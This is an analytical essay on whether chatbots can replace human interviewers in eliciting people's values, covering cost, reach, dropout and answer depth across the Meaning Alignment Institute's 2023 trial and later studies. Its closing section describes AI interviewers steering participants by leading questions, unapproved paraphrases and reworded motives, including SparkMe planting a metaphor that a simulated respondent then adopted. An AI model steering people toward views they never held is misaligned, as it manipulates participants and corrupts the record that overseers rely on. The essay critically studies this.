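| Interviewer | One person or a small team | GPT-4 |
| Opening question | A meaningful moment in the subject's own life | What ChatGPT should consider when it answers a stranger |
| Setting | A conversation, sometimes with several listeners | A typed chat, alone |
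| People interviewed | Fellow students, friends and people connected with a design project | Paid participants, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation |
| Result | A sentence joining context, attention and meaning | A card with a title, a summary and a list, possibly from someone else's chat |
| Purpose | Learning to interview, or designing something | Shaping how ChatGPT behaves |

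The change of question is probably the most important. A participant could take the question to be about how they live, how they would answer the girl themselves, or how ChatGPT should answer her. Klingefjord and colleagues say they asked people what values they would use themselves, but in their opening message they asked about ChatGPT. They accept that the best values for a language model may sometimes be different, for example in therapy, where an AI system's ideal role may not match a human therapist's. A father might want ChatGPT to stay neutral about how other people raise their children but be far from neutral himself when raising his own son, so he could sincerely give either answer.

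One of the trial's cards, "Igniting Curiosity", shows the confusion. According to the card, ChatGPT should spark curiosity in the user, and the first item on its list is moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A chatbot that communicates by text cannot see this, so either the participant or GPT-4 seems to have taken a value from how people treat each other in person and applied it to a chatbot. The developers may have wanted this, since they were looking for human wisdom that ChatGPT could use. But nobody can tell from the card whether the participant lives by this value or only thinks a chatbot should.

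The new question may also have caused some of the trouble GPT-4 had to deal with. People who hear the word "abortion" and learn that they can influence ChatGPT are likely to answer with political positions, while those who have just been thinking about a meaningful five minutes are more likely to tell a story. Getting past slogans is an achievement, but a human interviewer who began with the School's question might have met fewer of them. On the other hand, some people may find it easier to talk about a stranger's problem than their own, so the trial's question could have drawn out participants who would have told the School very little.

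The trial's cards also differ from the School's sentence in having no line for context. Instead, a language model generated short phrases from the original questions, such as "When advising someone in distress", and the developers attached these to the links between cards. Participants saw the contexts when they voted, but they did not have to work out when their own value applied and when something else mattered more. If a card seems vaguer than one of the School's sentences, the format may be the reason.

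The trial also had no human interviewer for comparison. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two control studies, each with 300 Americans, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One study repeated an earlier public consultation on rules for AI. The other used the abortion question, and its first statements were 25 opening answers from the chatbot interviews. These studies compare voting on statements with the whole process of interviews, cards and stories. If participants preferred the process, it may be because they liked being interviewed, and they might have liked a human interviewer just as much.

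To isolate the interviewer's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a human or a chatbot, and to a question about their own life or about ChatGPT. All four groups would need the same card format, and everyone would need to see their own draft before any matching. The School's interviews and the trial differ in both interviewer and question, so a difference between their cards could come from either or both. The two effects could also cancel out, leaving no difference.

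## How far chatbots widened reach and cut cost

The 2023 trial showed that a chatbot can interview hundreds of strangers about their values within weeks. The Meaning Alignment Institute published its report on the first 500 people about five weeks after it called for participants. The trial could not separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of the question.

### Five hundred people in five weeks

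Klingefjord and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paid for a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes to chat, make any corrections to the card, choose which of other people's values were wise, and judge three short stories about someone moving from one value to another. The chat itself must have been shorter, probably close to the ten minutes that the School for Social Design expects a practised interviewer to take.

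In the trial, 97% of participants reached a values card and roughly 15 people did not. The Meaning Alignment Institute had claimed more in its first report, writing that "everyone" could complete the process in 15 to 20 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues do not explain what happened to the people who did not reach a card, or report how many others opened the study and left before the chat began.

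Each participant used about 35,000 tokens on average. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. This makes a chatbot more expensive than a poll, though still cheaper than a human interviewer. Klingefjord and colleagues list the token use as a drawback, because Pol.is, the platform in their control studies, needs no language model. They also list the 15 minutes the process takes, which they think could limit where it is useful.

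The stated reason for interviewing only Americans was cost, which is surprising for a method that is supposed to scale. The model's fees can't have been the main obstacle.

### What one interview costs

In 2023, OpenAI charged developers $0.03 per 1,000 tokens that the standard version of GPT-4 read and $0.06 per 1,000 that it wrote, so 35,000 tokens cost between $1.05 and $2.10. The actual cost was probably near the bottom of that range, because a chatbot processes the instructions and the whole conversation again before each reply, and so reads far more than it writes.

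Later models cost much less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the same 35,000 tokens would cost between 4 and 35 cents. A model that reasons at length before each reply would use more tokens, so the saving may be smaller in practice.

The only timings for human interviewers are the School's own estimates of ten minutes with practice and up to an hour without. The table assumes a wage of $30 an hour because the School's students were learning and weren't paid.

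| Interviewer | Interviewer-hours for 500 people | Cost per interview | Cost for 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 2023 prices | 0 | $1.05 to $2.10 | $525 to $1,050 |
| GPT-5 at 2025 prices | 0 | $0.04 to $0.35 | $22 to $175 |
| Practised human, ten minutes | 83 | $5 | $2,500 |
| Beginner, one hour | 500 | $30 | $15,000 |

On these figures, GPT-4 saved about $3 or $4 per interview compared with a practised human interviewer, or less than $2,000 over the whole trial. Compared with a beginner, it saved about $28 per interview. The School's team version would cost even more, because several interviewers question one person. Even a free AI model would save only another dollar or two per participant.

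Participants also have to be paid, whether a person or a chatbot interviews them. At $12 an hour, 15 minutes of a participant's time costs $3, more than GPT-4's tokens cost. A slow human interviewer therefore increases both participant pay and interviewer pay. An hour-long interview would cost $12 for the participant and $30 for the interviewer.

Chatbot interviews do not necessarily take less of the participant's time. Guven and colleagues compared 20 AI-led chat interviews with 21 human-led ones. The AI-led interviews averaged 30.3 minutes and the human-led ones 26.7. Five of the AI-led interviews ran past 40 minutes, compared with one of the human-led ones. The AI asked more than twice as many questions, so participants gave more material per minute, but a researcher paying by the hour would have paid slightly more per participant.

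The trial's largest expense was probably the work of designing the process, building the software and analysing the results. By these estimates, tokens and participants together came to between $2,000 and $2,600 before Prolific's fee, while OpenAI's grant was $100,000. The control studies needed another 600 participants, but most of the grant must still have been left. A team of human interviewers would also have needed some of the design, software and analysis, but not the chatbot.

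The institute next wanted to collect values from people around the world on 100 cases instead of three. It estimated that it would need $50,000 "just to gather participants and pay for inference" (running the model), but did not say how many people this would cover. The American trial had about 167 participants per case. At that rate, 100 cases would need nearly 17,000 people, leaving about $3 per person to cover both their time and the model. At $12 an hour and GPT-4's 2023 prices, $50,000 would pay for 10,000 to 12,000 people, or 100 to 120 per case. The estimate is plausible if the institute planned on smaller groups, lower pay or a cheaper model.

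### Training and time

A chatbot saves much more time when the training of human interviewers is counted. One of the School's students was due to practise for four to twelve hours. Twenty interviewers who each did the same would need 80 to 240 hours in total, about one to three times the 83 hours they would then spend interviewing. That total doesn't include the time of the guides and mentors who taught them. A project that skipped the training would have to allow for interviews closer to an hour long.

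A chatbot's developers also have to test and rewrite its instructions, but they do this only once, however many people take part. A school that wanted to work in a second language would have to find and train a second group of interviewers. A language model that already handles the language can start at once, although someone who speaks it should still check the results.

At the scale of the trial, a chatbot's speed matters fairly little. Twenty practised interviewers could each talk to 25 people in a little over four hours, so they could finish all 500 interviews in a day or two if everyone turned up on time. But arranging 500 appointments is a lot of work, and a chatbot makes it unnecessary. In the study described in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants followed a link when it suited them. The paper reports this as a convenience rather than a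 proven saving, because the researchers did not measure their own labour, the cost or the net time saved.

With larger samples, the chatbot's main advantage is that it can run many interviews at once. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) collected 1,803 complete chat interviews from Americans in three days in July 2024. Anthropic's AI interviewer later spoke to more than 80,000 people in a week. At ten minutes each, that many interviews would take over 13,000 hours, so finishing them in a week would require about 335 human interviewers working 40 hours each with no breaks between conversations. At an hour each, the same work would need about 2,000 interviewers.

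Human interviewers have worked at nearly that scale, but more slowly. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* names two earlier projects with about 60,000 participants each, the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" and the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimonies about genocide. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* warns against comparing Anthropic's project with these on headcount alone, because the earlier projects' depth and stakes were "of a different order".

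### From 500 people to 80,000

Anthropic has taken chatbot interviewing furthest. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first test with 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. A version of Claude interviewed each of them for about 10 to 15 minutes about how they used AI at work. Human researchers still edited the interview plan that Claude had drafted, and worked with the model on the analysis afterwards.

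For the second study, in December 2025, Anthropic used a pop-up message to invite people with an account on its Claude website to take part. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had done so, in 70 languages. Unlike most organisations, Anthropic could recruit from its own users and did not have to find participants through a company like Prolific.

These interviews were about AI, and no one received a values card. Participants answered a fixed list of questions, and Claude adapted follow-ups to their replies. The questions included what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued.

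Some of the follow-ups were similar to Edelman's. Many people began by talking about productivity, and Claude then asked what they hoped it would make possible. Someone who wanted help with email might turn out to want more time with their family. In the School's terms, the interviewer had moved past a goal and closer to a source of meaning. In a values interview, the next question would have been what the person pays attention to when they are with their family. Claude instead sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories, such as "time freedom" or "personal transformation". This makes 80,000 answers easy to count, but the categories are about as broad as the one-word values the card format was meant to replace.

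The study therefore shows that a chatbot can hold short, open-ended conversations with a very large number of people. It doesn't show that tens of thousands of people would get as far as listing their attentional policies, or that matching cards would still work with so many. Matching would be harder across languages, because the model would have to determine whether a card from a Korean interview and one from a Spanish interview list exactly the same things to attend to.

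Since the 2023 trial, no larger study appears to have drafted values cards from interviews with people. In March 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were already training a model on a "new, larger moral graph", but the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of research projects describes that graph as "synthetic", meaning that a language model generated the material. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the project, Klingefjord also planned to generate the data and to pay people only to evaluate the finished model. The institute later released a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, whose page describes its training data as a synthetic set of conversations about values.

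The institute planned two other projects that would have involved more people, but its project list gives both as unfunded. One was a moral graph about housing policy in San Francisco, and the other was a test of a market based on people's values, with around 300 participants. The institute's launch post for the trial said the process could "potentially have billions of participants", but it has published results from only about 500.

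Involving a billion people would also take much more than paying for tokens. At 15 minutes each, they would spend 250 million hours on the process, even with a cheaper model, and someone would have to persuade them that taking part was worth their time.

### Who still does not take part

The trial's sample clearly improved on the School's circle of students, friends and contacts, but it represented Americans only on age, sex and political affiliation. Everyone in it had signed up to a website for paid studies and was willing to type to a chatbot about their values. The institute had not yet compared results by income but hoped to.

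Anthropic's larger sample is less representative. It consists of people who already used Claude and chose to answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had found enough value in AI to keep using it. Of the 80,508 people interviewed, about 38,000 were in North America or Western Europe. Only about 5,000 were in South Asia, where roughly a quarter of the world's population lives, and about 2,000 were in sub-Saharan Africa. A sample of 2,000 is large enough to be useful, but people in Africa who use Claude are likely to differ from their neighbours in education, income and internet access, and interviewing more Claude users would not correct for this.

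The first study had a similar problem. Anthropic recruited the professionals through websites for paid online tasks, and warned that the group was mostly Western and might be more positive about AI, or more experienced with it, than other workers. In a separate survey, Anthropic asked Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 instead of interviewing them.

Even in a representative group, some participants might get better cards than others. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute worried that the process would work better for Europeans and Americans than for, say, Nigerians. People with better English or more education might get better cards, while others became frustrated and left. The institute also worried that asking for values instead of preferences takes more introspection, which "may inadvertently privilege some over others".

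The institute promised to collect data on these problems, but the trial could provide little. Its sample was American, so it could not show how the process works for Nigerians. The published results compare participants by political party and mention age and gender, but do not compare them by education or by how well they write English.

The high success rate is weak evidence that participants were equally able to take part, because GPT-4 could produce a card even for someone who struggled. Participants who struggled would then have contributed less to the content of their cards.

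Evidence on dropout comes from other kinds of AI interview, and the rates vary widely. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, which recruited from a market research panel, about 90% of the recorded interviews were complete (1,803 finished and 195 abandoned). In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI phoned people, and only 30 of the 70 who answered finished the survey. Of the 40 who didn't finish, 29 hung up during the introduction. Nearly three-quarters of the 41 people who answered at least one question finished. A values interview that phoned people without warning might lose most of them before it reached a question about values.

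*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study of text and voice interviews with people from online panels, began with 1,039 people and ended with 571 usable interviews. Some people dropped out, and the researchers excluded interviews that they could not link to a survey response or in which the participant replied fewer than five times. Someone who replies so few times is unlikely to have said much about their values, so a project that wants thoughtful cards may need to recruit far more people than it can use.

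The clearest evidence about who drops out comes from job applications. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which only 25% of the candidates invited to a 30 to 40 minute AI interview completed it. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out, and candidates with a bachelor's degree were 2.7 points less likely to drop out than those without one. These differences are small next to the 75% who didn't finish, but those who did finish were slightly more educated, as the institute feared. Job applicants and participants in paid studies give up for different reasons, so the rates themselves probably don't apply to paid studies.

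A chatbot that speaks could include people whom the trial's written format shut out. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) describes a survey of women in India, 82% of whom had at most a primary education and 38% no formal schooling. Many more of them completed the survey when an AI asked the questions aloud than when they had to use paper or a web form. Completion rates were highest, at 83% and 89%, for two versions that asked for consent respectfully and used a culturally familiar style of conversation. The researchers do not claim to know which features made the difference, and answering a survey is easier than explaining what one pays attention to in a meaningful choice. Still, most of these women would have struggled to type answers in the 2023 trial, and a spoken interview would at least let them start.

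## Whether chatbots draw out answers as deep as people do

Many people who study survey and interview methods think a chatbot interviewer suits some purposes and not others, depending on its design. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) call this "fitness for purpose" in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review of AI interviewers that speak. They think such interviewers are most useful when human ones are hard to get, when the topic is embarrassing, and when a study does not depend on follow-up questions or on reading emotions. By that test, a values interview is a poor fit because, although it may well be sensitive, it depends almost entirely on follow-up questions. Three of the four reviewers work for VKL Research, whose own AI telephone survey is one of the studies they assess, so they have no reason to understate what the technology can do.

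### Keeping the instrument under control

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for using chatbots in serious interview research. Researchers need to control how the chatbot words its questions, or they can't compare interviews. They need a model that others can rerun unchanged, which is not guaranteed with a commercial model because the company can change or withdraw it mid-study. They also need to keep participants' answers confidential, which is harder when every message goes to an outside company.

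Their platform, also called AInterviewer, is free software that tries to meet all three. Researchers write a guide with main questions, which the platform can ask word for word. Language models handle the rest in separate steps. One step checks whether the participant has already answered the next question, has refused to answer, or has been asked enough follow-ups. Another can reword a main question to reflect something the participant said earlier. A third writes the follow-ups, using examples from the guide. The models can run on the researchers' own computers, and researchers can share their exact settings so others can repeat the study.

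The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 trial only partly met these conditions. Its developers published their code, and everyone who picked the same question saw the same opening request. But GPT-4 worded the chatbot's later messages. Because GPT-4 was a commercial model, participants' messages, including some about their own abortions, went to an outside company.

Control over wording also helps least with follow-up questions, where a values interview needs it most. In an example from the School for Social Design, an invented character named Andrew thinks he values honesty. Asking whether he also enjoys tackling big problems by reading in a library shows otherwise, but nobody could put that question in a guide before meeting him. AInterviewer would have to produce it in the step that writes follow-ups, where the researchers have the least control.

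### Forty-one students

Guven and colleagues used an early version of this system in a randomised experiment. University students talked about two occasions when they had needed help with their studies, one when they got it and one when they didn't ask for it. Two human interviewers, who had some training or research experience but were not experts, interviewed 21 of the students, and the AI interviewed the other 20. Everyone typed through the same chat window, with participants and interviewers in adjacent rooms. Participants knew whether their interviewer was a human or the AI. The human interviewers and the AI used the same guide and instructions.

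| | Human-led | AI-led |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.3 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| Average time to produce a question | 39 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Questions per interview | 14 | 31 |
| Text from the participant per interview | 1,968 characters | 3,244 characters |
| Text per answer | 150 characters | 112 characters |
| Specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Relevance, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
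| Participants who skipped a question | 0 | 5 |

The first five rows cover exposure, methodologists' term for how much time an interviewer spends with someone and how much material the interview produces. The AI drew about 65% more text per interview because it asked many more questions. The number of questions was partly the researchers' choice, since their guide set a maximum of 44 and seven of the 20 AI-led interviews reached it. Individual answers were about a third longer with a human interviewer, but this difference was not statistically significant after Guven and colleagues corrected for making nine comparisons.

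Two coders scored a sample of 395 answers without being told whether a person or a chatbot had asked the questions. An answer was specific if it gave concrete details of a particular experience, and relevant if it stayed on the topic. Nearly all the answers were relevant with either kind of interviewer. Answers given to human interviewers scored slightly higher on specificity, but the difference was not statistically significant.

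Five participants, all interviewed by the AI, used the skip button a total of 22 times. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that people may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that the AI's many follow-ups became repetitive. Five people are too small a sample to determine which explanation is right.

An experiment with 41 people can detect large differences, such as the AI's greater speed, but it can easily miss moderate ones. The results for specificity are compatible with anything from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36. The experiment could therefore have missed a real human advantage of half a point, which would matter on a five-point scale. The coders' agreement on specificity also fell just short of the usual standard. The relevance result is more precise, ruling out a difference of more than about a tenth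 of a point, but it shows only that people answered the questions they were asked.

The experiment also compared a weak version of each interviewer. The AI ran on a small model (7 billion parameters), and Gårdhus and colleagues report that a larger one has since written better follow-ups. The human interviewers had to type, could not see or hear the participant, and had no warm-up conversation in their guide. Guven and colleagues expect people to have a bigger advantage face to face, and they do not think their results show that AI can replace experts. Their human interviewers were probably closer in experience to the School's students than to a teacher like Edelman.

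On the first day of Guven and colleagues' study, the AI interviewer repeated questions, and in one interview it wrote long passages unrelated to the topic. The researchers discarded that day's four AI-led interviews and fixed the system, so the published figures come from a chatbot that was working properly. Researchers who collect hundreds of interviews over a weekend might not notice such a fault until they had finished.

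Chopra and Haaland in 2023 and Geiecke and Jaravel in 2024 showed that a language model could run an interview from a list of broad topics. Also in 2024, Wuttke and colleagues tried human and AI interviewers on a small group of students in *AI Conversational Interviewing*. Guven and colleagues call their later study the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews, despite the earlier study of students. A few months after the first version of their paper, *MimiTalk* also compared the two kinds of interviewer, using the same outline for both and analysts who did not know which kind had conducted each interview.

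In one of two experiments in *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, either a language model or a human supplied the questions for getting to know each child, and then every child answered the same questions about an event staged for the study. Children in the model's group talked more, gave more detailed answers and later remembered the event more accurately. Children liked both interviewers equally. This counts against the idea that only a person can put someone at ease. However, the researchers could compare the children's answers with a record of what really happened, and a values interview has no such record.

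### What the follow-ups are like

The evidence on follow-up questions from around the time of the trial is mixed. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), 399 people each talked to one of three chatbots. Two used a language model, and the third asked fixed questions. According to Tirumala and colleagues' summary, the language models tended not to press for personal examples or a person's particular motives, the two things a values interviewer most needs to ask about. The reviewers also cite a study of product testing in which GPT-4, the model used in the trial, drew less detailed feedback than a list of follow-ups written in advance. Two other studies they cite found that a model's follow-ups made answers deeper.

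Newer models are better at deciding when to ask a follow-up question. *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026) used ten interviews in which a person read out 54 questions in Russian about the respondent's life and asked no follow-up questions. Six language models then read the answers and decided where to follow up. Three specialists in the psychology of language judged the results, and when a model chose to move on, they agreed at least 85% of the time.

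The models had very different styles. GPT-5 Chat asked about 19 follow-ups per interview, and the specialists were more likely to find its follow-ups necessary than those of any other model. Grok 4 asked about 46, often after answers that were already complete, and in one interview it brought up the respondent's high neuroticism score 24 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the warmest. Switching models during a values project would therefore change the interviewer's manner even if the instructions stayed the same.

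One of the 54 questions asked which values guide the respondent's decisions. Edelman would expect slogans in reply. The study cannot show whether the follow-ups drew out anything deeper from people, because GPT-4o played the respondent and answered all of them. The specialists could judge whether a question was sensible, but not how a real person would have answered it. The study also had no follow-ups written by human interviewers for comparison.

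In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), Ivey, Liang and colleagues had five AI interviewers question 450 real people about managing their weight, Asian American identity and politics, or using AI at work. All five interviewers ran on the same language model and worked from the same guides, so the differences between them came from how their developers had set them up. The one that drew out the most relevant material asked a specific question on every topic in the guide, pressed for an example when an answer was thin, and made it clear when it was moving on. This is good evidence for the methodologists' view that the design matters as well as the model. Similarly, *SparkMe* (2026) reports that its interviewer beat MimiTalk's on coverage and depth, although the developers were testing their own system.

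Repetition was the most common cause of a bad experience in the study by Ivey and colleagues. Some interviewers repeated a question when an answer seemed insufficient, and one participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". The trial's design runs a similar risk, because GPT-4 had instructions to keep asking until it could confidently write a value. Someone with nothing more to say might agree to anything that would end the interview.

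Participants still often rate AI interviewers highly. In the 2026 study *AI Conversational Interviewing*, respondents found the interviewer polite, clear, motivating and impartial, and gave it a lower but still positive score for compassion. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) tested an interviewer that made its questions harder or easier depending on how much each participant seemed to know. The 246 participants rated their satisfaction at 4.38 on average.

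People can rate a chatbot interview positively and still find that it lacked depth. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* analysed responses from 66 people in Brazil who had talked to a customised ChatGPT about their work for 10 to 15 minutes. About 91% rated the experience positively, but when asked about weaknesses, 29% chose generic questions, 29% limited sensitivity to their answers and 27% a lack of depth. When asked to compare human and AI interviewers, 38% leaned towards a human and 20% towards the AI, with the rest in the middle, though the researchers warn that the question's wording was unclear. All 66 had finished the interview, so the figures exclude anyone who gave up in frustration.

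Employers can judge an interview by what happens afterwards, which is a better measure than satisfaction. According to *Chatbot Interviewers Fill More Jobs*, applicants for customer service jobs were more likely to get an offer, accept it and still be in the job a month later if an AI had interviewed them instead of a recruiter. An AI can evidently find out what an employer needs to know. Values cards have no comparable outcome to check, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether an interview about values went well.

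### What people will tell a machine

Depth also depends on whether people are willing to say what they know about themselves. Tirumala and colleagues cite decades of research suggesting that people are more candid with machines about sensitive matters. Most of this research predates language models, and much of it concerns questions with short answers, such as whether someone has ever done a particular thing. Making a machine more humanlike may undo part of the benefit. In one study they cite, people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but were also slightly more inclined to make themselves look good.

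Recent studies of AI interviewers partly support this. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, which asked about money, crime and violence, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI as with a person. But few people took part, and people who feel comfortable may still not be frank. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found that some people relaxed because no human was listening, while others made less effort for the same reason and gave shallower answers. The paper suggests that bots may make it easier to start talking but also "lower the ceiling for narrative depth".

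People may even tell a chatbot too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that oversharing was common among 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed about a sensitive topic. Letting them edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced identifying details without making the answers less useful. Participants in the 2023 trial could edit their card, which contains no story, but the transcript behind it may reveal much more. The Meaning Alignment Institute wants outsiders to be able to audit those transcripts, so participants would have good reason to want to edit them too.

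Laboratory experiments suggest that people bring up similar topics whether the listener is a person or a machine. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) describes three experiments in which 114 people in total answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that comparisons of this kind found no significant difference in the topics people chose. But all three listeners followed a script, so the experiments do not show what happens when an interviewer responds to an answer and asks for more.

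An interviewer also has to notice when someone would rather not continue. Some participants in *InterviewPlayground* felt uncomfortable discussing matters such as discrimination in detail. They often used a button to report the question or left the researchers a note afterwards, rather than telling the AI. An AI that has only the participant's words will miss this discomfort and may keep asking. Speech does not yet solve the problem, because the systems that Tirumala and colleagues reviewed turn speech into text before the model processes it, which removes the tone of voice. A skip button like the one in Guven and colleagues' experiment is a simple remedy, since people seem willing to press one when talking to a machine.

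The trial provides some evidence that people are candid with chatbots, since 60 participants revealed a lot in a few minutes by mentioning that they had had or considered an abortion. It is unknown whether they would have told a human interviewer the same things. People may also hold back different things from a person than from a machine, so human interviewers and chatbots might draw out different values from the same participant.

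### Whether more text means a better card

The clearest advantage of AI interviewers in these studies is that they collect more text. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, tested how useful that extra text is. They gathered 343 interviews from 14 published research projects and used a language model to score nearly 17,000 answers by how much each had contributed to its project's findings. They first checked that the model agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

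Longer answers contributed slightly more, but relevance to the research question was about eleven times as strong a predictor as length. The second-strongest predictor was whether an answer explained why something mattered to the person, which was nearly three times as strong as length. How clearly people expressed themselves made no measurable difference. The result for explanations is encouraging for values interviews, because the follow-ups in both the School's method and the trial are meant to find out why something matters. The weak effect of length also suggests that 65% more text could add very little.

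In Guven and colleagues' experiment, the average answer to the AI was 112 characters, or about 20 words, and the average answer to a human was only a few words longer. Neither is long enough for a story like the one about being honest with a friend, where the value becomes clear only from what the narrator expected on Monday and had decided by Tuesday. Thirty-one short answers might together tell such a story, or they might just be separate remarks.

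Longer interviews do not necessarily solve this. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly when given the transcripts and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the person helped no more than four fixed ones.

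Su and colleagues used a second language model to look for the reason behind the wrong predictions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described themselves in general terms. Someone might say that loyalty matters to them without indicating whether they would report a friend who cheated. The transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, and the researchers conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how people decide.

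This result is a reason to doubt that a values interview can be judged by how much people say about themselves. A values card is meant to record what a person pays attention to when making a particular kind of choice, and these transcripts lacked something close to this. However, the interviews were not designed to produce cards, and predicting choices is a harsh test of a card, since two people can pay attention to the same things and still choose differently. There was also no human interviewer, so the failure may be due more to the questions than to who asked them.

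Su and colleagues recommend asking people about past choices in which they had to give up one thing for another. The first of the School's three tests already does something similar, and a developer could add such a question to a chatbot's prompt. That might not be enough, because the four fixed follow-ups, which asked about things like a forced compromise and a rule the person had broken, did not improve the predictions either.

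No study appears to have compared human and chatbot interviewers on values cards. The nearest evidence comes from students typing about getting help with their studies, and it cannot rule out a moderate advantage for human interviewers even in that setting. A direct comparison would have to score the cards themselves. For each item on a card, judges who did not know whether a human or a chatbot had asked the questions could check the transcript for an occasion when the interviewee had actually paid attention to it.

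## Whether the chatbot finds values or suggests them

A values interview is supposed to change what people say. Someone starts with a slogan and ends with a card describing a value, often in words they have never used before. This makes it hard to tell whether the interviewer helped them describe a value they already lived by or suggested one they were happy to accept. Long, detailed answers don't show which happened, because people can talk at length about an idea the interviewer has just given them.

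### The developers' warning

In August 2023, before the trial began, the Meaning Alignment Institute listed "leading the witness" as a pitfall to watch for. The chatbot might inspire people to accept cards that did not represent their true position, or plant false values in their minds to benefit whoever was running the system. The institute traced both dangers to its own methods. It had narrowed the vocabulary and what people could argue about to make the debate less heated, and it had given each participant a language model as a "buddy" to help them put their thoughts into words. It said it would collect data on the problem during the trial.

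The published results contain very little data on whether the chatbot finds values or suggests them. Klingefjord and colleagues list "model bias" as a limitation in their 2024 paper, but only for the stories GPT-4 wrote for the voting stage about people changing their values. They call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing these stories with real changes of mind from participants' chats.

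They do not mention the interview, where GPT-4 had more influence. A persuasive story could change how someone voted on two existing cards, but the interview determined what was on the cards. Apart from the participant's approval, the only safeguard the institute describes is that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values" or settling for one that merely sounds good. The institute does not explain how this check works. If GPT-4 was checking its own questions, it could easily have missed a problem that it had also missed when asking them.

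### Four ways to steer an interview

An interviewer can steer people, even without intending to mislead them, by which questions it asks, how it summarizes their answers, what kinds of answer it accepts, and how it asks them to approve the result.

Leading questions are the most familiar way for an interviewer to suggest an answer. The paper on SparkMe, an AI interviewer, prints an example without calling it leading. In a test, a language model played a legal professional who uses AI at work. SparkMe asked how this person "intentionally" used AI to get more insights, if they thought of it as a "stress test" for their own reasoning. The model, in character, began its reply by saying that it treated AI as a deliberate stress test for its own reasoning. SparkMe had supplied both the metaphor and the assumption that the person did this on purpose. Before it chooses a direction, SparkMe simulates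 how the conversation might go, and the idea of stress-testing first appeared in one of these simulated answers. SparkMe had then put part of that predicted answer into its question.

The developers offer this exchange as an example of SparkMe exploring a theme outside the interview guide. A question like this one would score well on their automated measures, which reward covering topics, finding new themes and building on earlier answers. A real lawyer might have rejected the metaphor.

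Researchers have paid much more attention to the answers AI interviewers collect than to how the interviewers behave, as *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* points out. Guven and colleagues, for example, compared how much text human and AI interviewers drew out, and how specific and relevant it was. Answers to a leading question can score well on all three measures. If an interviewer asks whether you felt proud when your son finished his homework, you can give a long, specific and relevant answer about pride, even though you might have said "relief" if asked how you felt.

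Surveys with fixed answers limit the risk that a chatbot will suggest values. Tirumala and colleagues describe how an AI interviewer can ask a respondent who answers "liberal" whether they mean "somewhat liberal" or "very liberal". Researchers write these options before the survey begins, and every respondent gets the same ones. A values interview has no such list, so GPT-4 had to generate its own options whenever a participant gave a vague answer.

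Suggestions are harder to notice when they come as paraphrases. In the trial's one complete published transcript, the chatbot begins nearly every message by summarizing what the participant just said and ends with a question. Interviewers at the School for Social Design also read answers back, but they stop to ask what fits. When a new question immediately follows a summary, most people will answer the question without commenting on the summary. The interviewer may then build on a statement that the participant never made or approved.

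The card format also steers people, in this case by the developers' design. If someone offers a "bad value" such as "making the suckers pay", the chatbot looks for a more relatable motive, such as "taking agency over my situation". The person may well have that motive, since nearly everyone wants some control over their life, but the card then records what they have in common with other people and leaves out what makes them different. According to the institute's launch post, the model also words the cards to make it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same one.

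The institute had good reasons for this. It wanted material for training an AI model, and nobody should train a model to exploit people. It also said openly that its process filters out group interests and should not be used for conflicts in which one side has to lose. The process is a defensible way to choose what to teach a model, but it is less suitable for finding out whether people's values conflict, because the interview removes many of the conflicts before anyone votes.

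In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute listed among the trial's main findings that people's underlying values are closer together than their slogans, and that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion. That may be true, but the chatbot had been looking for relatable motives. Some of the agreement must come from the way the interview works, and the trial can't show how much.

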